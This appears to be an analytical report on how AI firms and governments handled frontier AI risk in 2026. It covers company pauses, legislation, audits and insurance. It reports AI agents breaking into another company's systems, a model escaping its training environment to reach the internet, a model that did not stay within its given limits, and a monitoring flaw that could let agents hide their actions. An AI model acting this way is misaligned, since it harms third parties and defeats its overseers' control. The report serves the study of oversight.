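| July 2026 | Research use of frontier models that could run code or use tools to reach the internet | Other research | Gradually, after a check of each workload |
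| From 7 August | Internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules | Astra work that met the rules | As each project moved to a more secure system |
| August, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and tests | Mid-August, but 28 August for the largest planned run |
| From 20 September | Training of its most capable models, and internal use of them with tools | Sales and new releases | 1 October |
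| October | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Releases of smaller GPT-6.1 models | Still held back on 18 November |

Like OpenAI, Anthropic held back after its own models had breached other companies' systems. At the end of August it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

The August pauses were partial. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had resumed smaller-scale work while its largest run stayed on hold. OpenAI also kept selling tools for hacking research. Days after restricting work on Astra, it released GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved security professionals, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026). In OpenAI's own tests, the model carried out 95% of requests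 for risky tasks such as linking several software flaws into one attack, compared with 1.5% for the standard version.

OpenAI restricted Astra partly because early tests suggested that it might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, with extra safeguards.

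More than a year earlier, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had required strong safeguards for a model at this level during development as well as before release. So the rule existed before the accident, and OpenAI started to apply it while it was still uncertain whether Astra had reached the threshold. This is better evidence for voluntary rules than the dropped pause pledges are. However, the attack on Hugging Face had happened only weeks before, so nobody knows whether OpenAI would have been as strict without it.

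On 20 September, in another escape, a model in training got out of its closed environment and reached the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and set teams of agents to look for other ways out. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the agents found weaknesses in almost every remaining service with limited internet access. OpenAI said it had fixed what they found, and it resumed training on 1 October.

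Customers would hardly have noticed the pause in training. According to the dates in OpenAI's *Release*, the firm launched two models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, two days after the escape, and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, while training was still on hold. A pause in training delays the models that a firm would sell months later, so rivals may gain from it without taking any customers during the pause.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had cut off its frontier models from the live internet during training. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) explains that the models practise on saved copies of web pages instead. Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' internet access two weeks earlier, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). There is no sign of an agreement between the two rivals.

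InfoCom also reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, wasn't sure that the safety benefit of a firm disconnecting its data centres on its own would justify the trouble, because researchers would practically have to move into the buildings. OpenAI got part of that benefit with much less trouble by building an offline copy of the web.

### Did the pauses go beyond self-interest?

A company that cared only about profit might also have paused in August. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model earns $10 billion, spread evenly over the six months before a better one replaces it. If the replacement's release date stays the same, a two-week delay costs about $770 million. Suppose also that another attack like the one on Hugging Face would cost the company $20 billion in lost business and stricter rules. The delay then pays for itself if it makes another attack 4 percentage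 points less likely, which seems achievable given that summer's escapes.

The same company would not pause to prevent a catastrophe. In the earlier example of the trillion-dollar firm, halving the risk of catastrophe saved it only $500 million on average, less than this delay would cost.

Market failure can therefore explain most of what happened in 2026 as a late reaction. OpenAI tightened its controls under scrutiny from officials and the press, after its agents had broken into another company, and it resumed training within weeks. Anthropic also had a selfish reason to worry about accidents, including those at other firms. It warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

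However, the firms did give something up. OpenAI claims that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimates that its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Both claims come from a company that benefits from appearing careful, but the work stoppages would be hard to invent because they affected thousands of researchers.

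OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model, is the best evidence that an AI firm has made a real sacrifice for safety. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because internal tests showed that it didn't reliably stay within the limits it had been given. On 9 November, its competitor Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Announcements* called its most capable models for demanding technical work. Nine days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still cited the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of safety slowing the company's releases.

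OpenAI kept a costly precaution while a rival gained, which would count against the market failure lens, but three facts weaken that evidence. OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait, because an agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product and a business that gave it access to its computers might sue. It also had a substitute to sell, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it had advertised as nearly as intelligent as the original Astra for coding and professional work, at a fifth of the price. And nine days is too short to show whether OpenAI would keep waiting if customers left.

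Anthropic didn't slow down to match OpenAI after its rival stumbled, though nothing suggests that it rushed out its new models because of the stumble. It began presenting its shares to investors the next day. It had warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar limits. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

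Outsiders still can't confirm how much safer the pauses made OpenAI. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study risks from advanced AI, reported finding several new weaknesses in its internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI has also promised to keep its frontier models offline during training until better safeguards justify wider access, but it hasn't defined how much better they must be. If it reconnects them after a rival pulls ahead, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the safeguards had improved enough or waiting had put it at too great a disadvantage.

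## How have governments handled frontier AI since 2023?

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough, because OpenAI decides how much they see. A legislature could give inspectors the right to examine those safeguards and the power to stop a system that fails. If the government failure account is right, governments will have waited for visible victims before acting, hired too few people and written rules that firms can ignore with little penalty. The first widely reported victim of loss of control was Hugging Face in July 2026, so a law addressing that risk counts as early if it passed before then.

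### A federal order that lasted 15 months

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, how they protected its weights, and what their safety tests had found. Hardly any model had used that much computation at the time. The order did not give officials the power to block a release.

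Biden's administration also asked Congress to legislate, but little happened, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator, admitted in November 2026 that "there's a perception that we haven't done anything", three years after his party set up a working group on AI. A president can issue or cancel an executive order without Congress, and Trump cancelled Biden's on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

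Under Trump's order of 2 June 2026, developers may give officials access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licences or approvals.

Yet later that month the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's newest models offline. Officials acted on a reported weakness before it had caused any publicly known harm, and against a rich and politically active company. The government failure lens predicts none of this. But the officials used an export law, and there was no federal safety standard for the models to meet, so other developers couldn't know what might trigger a second order. The government was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, which makes it harder to be sure that safety was the only motive.

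### What do California and New York require?

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which has no such ban but requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, and they may not punish employees who report a serious danger.

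SB 53 turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the developer still decides what to promise. A developer that finds its framework too strict can publish a weaker one and explain why. Even if Anthropic's pledge to pause had been part of such a framework, the company could have withdrawn it this way.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes. A fine that size can embarrass a company, but it can't offset the profit from releasing a major model early.

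SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count too, if the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has risen. A break-in that costs another company money but injures nobody might not qualify.

New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature had passed a version that banned releases posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated that clause away. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. lockestep1776 argues in *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine* that developers will work to the shorter deadline, so New York has set the rule for companies based in California. The newsletter favours a single federal standard, but this example could also support state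 laws, because the stricter state raised the standard for everyone. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois as having a frontier AI law.

These laws are unusual. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* cites a survey that found 276 state laws on AI from 2023 to 2025, only 33 of which regulated how private businesses develop or use it. The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*, a student opinion piece, criticizes states for concentrating on visible and politically salient harms such as fake images. Theories about voters and blame would predict this focus.

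A state can also repeal a binding law before it takes effect. Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024, aimed mainly at discrimination, and delayed its start twice. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case. Three weeks later the governor signed a replacement that dropped the original law's duty of care and risk assessments. In July, according to lockestep1776, the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, voted to seek comments on a statement that federal law overrode the original law, which Colorado had already repealed.

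The federal government wanted to override the frontier laws as well. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI regulation, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework for Congress. In *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, Mowshowitz read the framework as an attempt to override SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing them, though he praised other parts, including its free speech protections.

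### What does the White House accord bind anyone to?

The accord of September 2026 came after the summer's break-ins. Its text, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is one page long. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it, including its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
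2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

In the accord, the signatories say they "will" meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, but only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a former negotiator for the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States. That committee's agreements must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable.

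The closing lines are a little stronger, since they say the companies "are committed to doing this". But the accord carries no penalties and doesn't require anyone to publish an audit, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could choose a lenient auditor and keep the findings secret without breaking the accord. The deadlines for hiring auditors and adopting minimum standards came later and are also voluntary.

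The accord might still bind the companies indirectly. American law forbids businesses to deceive consumers, so the FTC could bring a case against a company that publicly and falsely claimed to have an independent auditor. But Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with bad actors, and left out the FTC.

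The day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Unlike the accord, an investigation can force companies to hand over documents, but it is weak evidence of enforcement until the agency brings a case or imposes an order.

Opinions of self-regulation differ less along party lines than one might expect. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the federal communications regulator, had already argued against relying on industry self-regulation alone in a Brookings Institution article, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

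Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, is the harshest of these critics. She compares the accord to Meta's experiments with governing itself from about 2018, which she thinks mainly served to delay government scrutiny. She wants prosecutors to use existing laws on negligence, defective products and deception now, and Congress to require testing and independent supervision. She also says that Amodei wants AI companies to police themselves, but she leaves out his request in June for compulsory tests and a government power to block releases.

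Existing law works well for break-ins, where a court can identify a victim and a developer can pay. It does much less about a catastrophe, because even the richest firm couldn't pay for the damage. Khan's plan also depends on the Trump administration, which she accuses of no longer enforcing the law against wealthy interests. She would also break up the AI giants, which could reduce conflicts of interest but could intensify the race if it created more frontier developers.

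PYMNTS reports that bank regulators in several countries had begun to act on AI-driven cyberattacks months before the accord, and that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves. These regulators already had staff, legal powers and a list of firms to supervise, and they would take the blame if a bank failed.

### What has Congress proposed?

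The break-ins changed attitudes in Congress within weeks. In September 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That bill would also have overridden state laws. On 7 October Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a plan for federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

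Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys the other proposals, which differ most in who could stop a model and when. The table includes Anthropic's draft, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | An imminent catastrophic risk, including from a model in development or internal use |
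| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA), in a review before release | The developer hasn't carried out the agency's recommendations |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Secretary | The system has caused certain catastrophic incidents |
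| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress itself, through a ban and a pause | The pause lasts until a federal safety agency exists |

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the NSA 30 days for each review, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government misses the deadline, the developer may release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk. This would protect firms from officials who delay to avoid blame, but an agency with too few reviewers would let dangerous models through by default. The law's effectiveness would therefore depend heavily on the agency's budget.

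Anthropic's draft would have prevented or at least slowed the June shutdown, because the Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge first. This requirement is a reasonable protection against political favouritism, but it would also put the burden of proof on the government, which knows less about the model than the developer does.

None of these proposals had become law by 1 December. The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027, with 56 of 100 senators and at least 259 of 435 representatives (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need the support of 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) welcomes the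 prospect of a veto because he thinks it will produce lighter rules.

Voters may push harder on AI than theories of rational ignorance predict. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two subjects, and the result may partly reflect concern about data centres alone. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures restricting data centres, perhaps because people can see a data centre and its effect on their electricity bill.

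Lau and colleagues also describe a dispute consistent with Niskanen's argument. Some Democrats want a special committee on AI, but several incoming committee leaders reportedly lobbied against one in the House to protect their own jurisdictions. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, told reporters that it made no sense to take AI away from his committee. He also hoped that the parties could agree on catastrophic risk, so politicians who defend their committee's territory may still care about the problem.

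### Europe delayed the other rules first

The European Union has gone further than any American legislature. Its AI Act became law in August 2024. Since August 2025, developers of the largest general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including help with weapons and loss of human control. They must also secure the models and report serious incidents.

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

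Such a fine could change a firm's decision. In an earlier example, a two-week delay cost a company about $770 million. The company would expect to lose money by breaking the rules to avoid that delay if it thought the chance of the maximum fine was above 51%. A Californian fine of $1 million would make almost no difference.

The Commission appears not to have fined any frontier developer or issued an order against one in the first four months. This is only weak evidence so far that the law doesn't constrain developers, because the Commission's cases against large technology companies usually take years. If a serious incident passes without an investigation, that will be much stronger evidence.

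In the same summer the EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Most of these duties were due in August 2026 and will now start in December 2027, with others following in August 2028. Public choice theorists expect delay, but the EU delayed its rules on familiar harms and kept those on unfamiliar catastrophes, which is the opposite of what they would expect.

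One explanation is that European lawmakers took the catastrophic risks seriously. Another is that the high-risk rules would have burdened thousands of European businesses, while the frontier rules fall mostly on a few American companies whose owners and employees don't vote in Europe. A third is that technical standards for the high-risk rules were late. The delay alone doesn't show which reason mattered most.

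### Britain tests models without a law

The British government set up its AI taskforce in 2023, before any visible accident, and the taskforce later became the AI Security Institute. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models. Its staff had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, though some took far more effort. The institute publishes its testing software for anyone to use and hosts the staff who prepare Bengio and colleagues' international report.

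But developers let the institute in voluntarily, and it can't fine them or block a release. This gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the firms, because if it published embarrassing results, it might not get the next model early. That could weaken its reports even if nobody asked it to soften them. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but at the end of 2026 Britain still had no frontier AI law.

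### Which risks do China's rules address?

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the state. Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated content. These rules apply to services for the public, so they don't cover models that a company only develops or uses internally.

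China's binding AI rules are mainly about what chatbots tell people, especially content the government considers a threat to its authority. A separate government framework discusses loss of control over AI and AI help with weapons, but companies don't have to follow it. China therefore acted early and forcefully on a risk to its rulers, but more gently on risks to everyone. Officials could later use the country's registration system to help control dangerous models.

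### Could the testing institutes keep up?

Congress gave the American testing institute up to $10 million for 2024. In 2025 its British counterpart had about £66 million a year (nearly $90 million). The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff that year, but they also had many other duties. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in the British institute's annual budget in about half a day and the American institute's 2024 funding in less than an hour and a half.

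This comparison makes the institutes look weaker than they are, because testing a model costs much less than building one. If a thorough test takes 20 specialists four weeks, and each costs $400,000 a year to employ, one test costs about $600,000 in staff time. Testing 36 new models a year would then cost about $22 million. The British institute could afford that, but the American one could not have in 2024, even before paying for computing power.

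So a rich country could buy competent testing for very little, and could hardly blame a shortage of money if it didn't. Pay is a bigger obstacle, since AI firms can offer a leading researcher many times a civil service salary. Even so, the British institute recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as Besley and Ghatak's theory of motivated workers predicts.

### What do 272 experts expect of governments?

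For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could change their answers after reading one another's reasons. They rated 24 risks and estimated the chance that each would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030.

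They held governments, regulators and standards bodies highly responsible for almost every risk, alongside the developers of general-purpose models. One wrote that "it ultimately falls on them to protect the public". Saeri and colleagues compare AI with other dangerous industries, where mandatory standards, enforcement and liability put pressure on the people responsible. They describe comparable mechanisms for AI as "nascent or absent".

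Governance failure, in which rules and oversight don't keep up with the technology, was one of the 24 risks. The experts didn't place it among the five most severe. But they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even if governments and firms made pragmatic efforts to reduce AI's risks. Only five other risks stayed above 10% in that case, so their estimate for governance failure was between 5% and 10%.

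The experts thought such efforts would lower the chance of competition between developers or states causing a catastrophe from 16.6% to 7%. They expected a smaller proportional fall for dangerous capabilities, from 21.5% to 12%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the efforts vague, so different experts may have imagined different policies.

These figures are expert opinions, and the $100 billion threshold is far less severe than extinction. The study is better evidence about who should act than about who will. The more hopeful scenario assumes that governments make sensible, cost-effective efforts, which public choice theorists doubt.

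### Neglect, or early law-making?

| Act | Before visible harm? | Funded? | Does it bind frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Yes | Partly | To report, until January 2025 |
| British institute, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| China's generative AI rules, 2023 | Yes, but mostly for other risks | Yes, through existing agencies | Yes, for public services |
| EU AI Act, frontier rules | Yes | Partly | Yes, with large fines |
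| California's SB 53, 2025 | Yes | No dedicated inspectors | Yes, with small fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Yes | A new state office | From January 2027, with small fines |
| US order against Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Yes | It needed little money | Yes, for about three weeks |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | The firms pay | No |

Someone who expects governments to neglect frontier AI risk can point to the United States. It matters most because most leading developers are American, yet Congress has passed no frontier safety law. One governor vetoed a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases and another had a similar ban removed in negotiations, leaving firms with publishing and reporting duties that cost them little. Trump cancelled the federal reporting rule, and his nonbinding accord came only after the break-ins.

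The dates can also support the opposite reading. Legislators in the EU, California and New York all passed binding laws on catastrophic risk before there were victims to show voters. The simplest version of public choice theory predicts that they would have waited. California's law also covers models that a firm uses only internally, and Newsom signed it about ten months before such a model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

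Governments have handled frontier AI differently. In an earlier illustration, an early, binding and well-funded law lowered someone's confidence in the government failure lens from 50% to 17%. The EU's law is only partly funded, so it is weaker evidence against the lens. Suppose a law like it has a 20% chance of passing if the lens fits the EU and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Confidence then falls from 50% to 29%.

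The evidence from Washington points the other way, but it is weaker. Congress passes few major laws on any subject, and honest disagreement about the danger can stall a bill just as bad incentives can. Suppose the chance of having no federal frontier AI law by the end of 2026 was 90% if the government-failure lens fits Washington and 60% if it doesn't. The absence of a law would then raise confidence that the lens fits from 50% to only 60%.

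## Can firms, governments and auditors check each other's failures?

A government that lacks the staff to inspect AI firms can make them pay a private auditor to do it. The auditor can offer engineers higher salaries than a ministry can and, unlike the firms, has no AI model to sell. But if the firms it inspects are its customers, it has a reason to please them.

### What happens when factories stop choosing their auditors?

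The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years.

About half the plants, chosen at random, could no longer pick their auditor. Each was randomly assigned one, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and independent engineers repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors.

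Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was over the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between plants, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. The auditors were also measuring something that engineers could check by measuring it again. An AI model's risks are harder to check, because two competent teams may disagree about whether the model could help make a weapon, and the model may behave better during the test than in use. In the experiment, the regulator could also shut down a plant that failed its audit,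 so honest reports had consequences.

Still, the Gujarat experiment is the best available evidence on who should pay an inspector. Under the White House accord, each AI company hires its own auditor, as the Gujarat factories did before the experiment. Anthropic's proposal to assign assessors at random would remove part of the conflict of interest this creates.

### Private regulators that compete

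Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, propose private regulators that would write rules as well as apply them, whereas auditors usually apply rules written by others. A government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators that could show their methods achieved it. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which and switch later. The government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that no longer met the target.

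Wolf thought public agencies could survive without doing their job well, and the plan tries to correct this. Private regulators would have to compete on cost and efficiency, and an engineer could leave an AI firm to start one. But a regulator could also win customers by being lenient.

Clark and Hadfield cite credit rating agencies as a warning. These companies grade how likely borrowers are to repay. American rules barred banks from buying poorly rated debt, and from the 1970s the borrowers paid for the ratings. In 2008 whole classes of mortgage securities fell from the top grade to junk almost overnight. The government had barely supervised the agencies and had shielded them from lawsuits. It also couldn't credibly threaten to withdraw their approved status, because so many financial rules depended on their ratings.

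Medical devices offer a more hopeful example. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single private audit of a manufacturer, and government assessors watch some audits to check the auditors. Participation grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 by August 2018. Capturing one government would not be enough to corrupt this system. The growth suggests that manufacturers like the system, but it doesn't show that devices became safer, and Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge the results.

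The plan suits frontier AI less well than it suits medical devices. Clark and Hadfield admit that two or three companies could hardly support a competitive market in regulators. There is also no accident rate for a catastrophe that has never happened, so a government would have to judge a regulator by its methods. That takes much of the expertise the plan was supposed to supply.

### Which payments keep a regulator alert?

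*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game to study how a government should pay private regulators. In its main example, a careful regulator spends 1 unit more than a lazy one and has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe firm, while a lazy regulator has no chance. Firms see how careful their regulator is before they decide whether to skip safety work.

The government can offer a bounty of 1.2 for catching unsafe firms. Or it can pay every regulator 1.2 and take the money back from any that missed an unsafe firm, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. The regulator's average profit is then:

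| What firms do | Careful, bounty | Lazy, bounty | Careful, vigilant | Lazy, vigilant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never act safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Act safely only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row shows firms that respond to inspection. A careful regulator deters these firms, so under a bounty it catches nobody and loses the 1 it spent. Regulators then learn to be lazy, and the firms go back to skipping safety work. Under the vigilant incentive, a careful regulator keeps its 1.2, while a lazy one has to return it.

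The vigilant incentive also has a weakness, shown in the top row. If firms act safely whatever the regulator does, a lazy regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2. In the simulations, some regulators therefore become complacent, and unsafe firms return.

Bova and colleagues also compare this market with a government agency that is equally good at catching unsafe firms. The agency deters more recklessness, but it also slows firms down when the risk is small enough to be worth taking. Private regulators tend to give up in those cases because they can't earn the payment. Bova and colleagues therefore think the market is the better choice when nobody knows how large the risk is.

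But they also find that excessive regulation matters little once the harm to outsiders is large. For catastrophic risks, the market's main advantage in the model therefore matters less, and the agency's stronger deterrence matters more. This comparison is biased toward the agency because the model assumes the agency is always careful.

Vigilant incentives also depend on the government discovering what a regulator missed. If the government learns of a mistake only through a catastrophe, taking back the regulator's payment is useless. The government would have to retest some models itself, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated some of the auditors' measurements.

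### Trading certification for legal protection

Clark and Hadfield would require every firm to hire a regulator. Ball, who fears that a central agency would attract lobbying, would make the arrangement voluntary. Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. As a reward for joining, certified developers would be protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits for damages) when a customer misused their model to hurt somebody.

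A developer would lose the protection by being reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the protection would never cover a model that escaped from the developer's own tests. The commission could license and investigate the private bodies but would have no broad power to write rules, which gives lobbyists less to ask for.

Ball also tries to stop firms from choosing the most lenient certifier. If the commission revoked a certifier's licence, all its clients would immediately lose their protection from lawsuits, so a careful firm would avoid a certifier that accepted careless ones. But this also makes revocation hard to use. If one certifier covered most of the industry, the commission would have to expose all those firms to lawsuits because of one firm's accident. It might hesitate, as the American government did with the rating agencies.

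The larger worry is that the protection gives developers less financial reason to prevent harm. Suppose there is a 2% chance that criminals will use a model to do $5 billion of damage, and that $30 million of extra safeguards would halve that chance. A developer that had to pay for the damage would save $50 million on average, so it would buy the safeguards. A certified developer would save nothing and would buy them only if its certifier insisted.

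Ball replies that courts set this price badly. Only about half the money from tort cases reaches the victims, juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and telephone companies don't pay for fraud committed by phone. But a telephone company can't listen to every call, whereas AI developers already screen requests for dangerous help, so it is reasonable to want them to have a financial motive to screen well.

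This dispute matters less for the largest catastrophes. In the earlier example, a trillion-dollar firm facing liability counted only $1 trillion of a $50 trillion harm, so removing liability would remove only a weak incentive. The protection does the most damage for accidents that a firm could pay for. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. The firm would then be liable again in the $5 billion case.

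A bill in Ohio would give developers less protection. A court would presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if the developer had submitted to a licensed verifier, but a victim could still prove otherwise (Hadfield and Freedman, *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*).

At a panel covered in Harvard Gazette's *Who's in charge here?* (2026), Avijit Ghosh, a researcher at Hugging Face, suggested a narrower exchange in which a firm would escape liability for a fault if it fixed the fault within 60 days of a report. He also opposed limiting model evaluation to a fixed list of organisations, because members of the public might find problems that the approved experts miss.

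### Compulsory insurance

An insurer that overlooks a danger has to pay for the damage, whereas an auditor may lose a client. This gives the insurer a reason to inspect carefully. But the insured firm has less reason to take care, so insurance can make accidents more or less likely.

Trout finds that insurance has reduced risk in some cases but not in others. American drivers who let an insurer monitor them became 30% safer. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance against rare disasters such as leaking storage tanks appears to have made them more careful. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who helped clients hide damaging information, which reduces claims but not harm.

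Trout uses such cases to work out when insurance would make frontier AI safer. The law would have to make insurance compulsory, because overconfident founders buy too little, and policies would have to cover the catastrophes that ordinary ones exclude. Liability should be clear and strict, so that insurers save money by preventing accidents rather than by winning in court.

Trout also proposes that one specialised insurer cover the few major developers, because it could then pay for safety research without benefiting competing insurers. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents and would have a reason to watch them, as American nuclear operators do. A developer could not satisfy the law with a pure captive, an insurer that it owns and that covers only its own risks.

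Insurance could correct developers' overoptimism as well as their selfishness. The firm willing to build the most powerful system fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurer with long experience of disasters has less reason to share that optimism. But a single insurer owned by the leading developers could keep out newcomers by overcharging them or refusing to cover them. Stigler thought industries wanted this sort of protection from governments.

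An insurer can also run out of money. If it covered the invented firm for $100 billion for a year, and the risk of catastrophe that year was 0.1%, it would pay out $100 million on average. Halving the risk with $10 billion of testing would save the insurer only $50 million, so it wouldn't demand the testing. Compulsory insurance could therefore do much more to prevent accidents costing billions than to prevent extinction.

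Insurers also have trouble with dangers nobody has thought of. They didn't foresee the September 11 attacks or the long Covid-19 shutdowns, though Trout points out that governments didn't either.

### State audit measures and embedded evaluators

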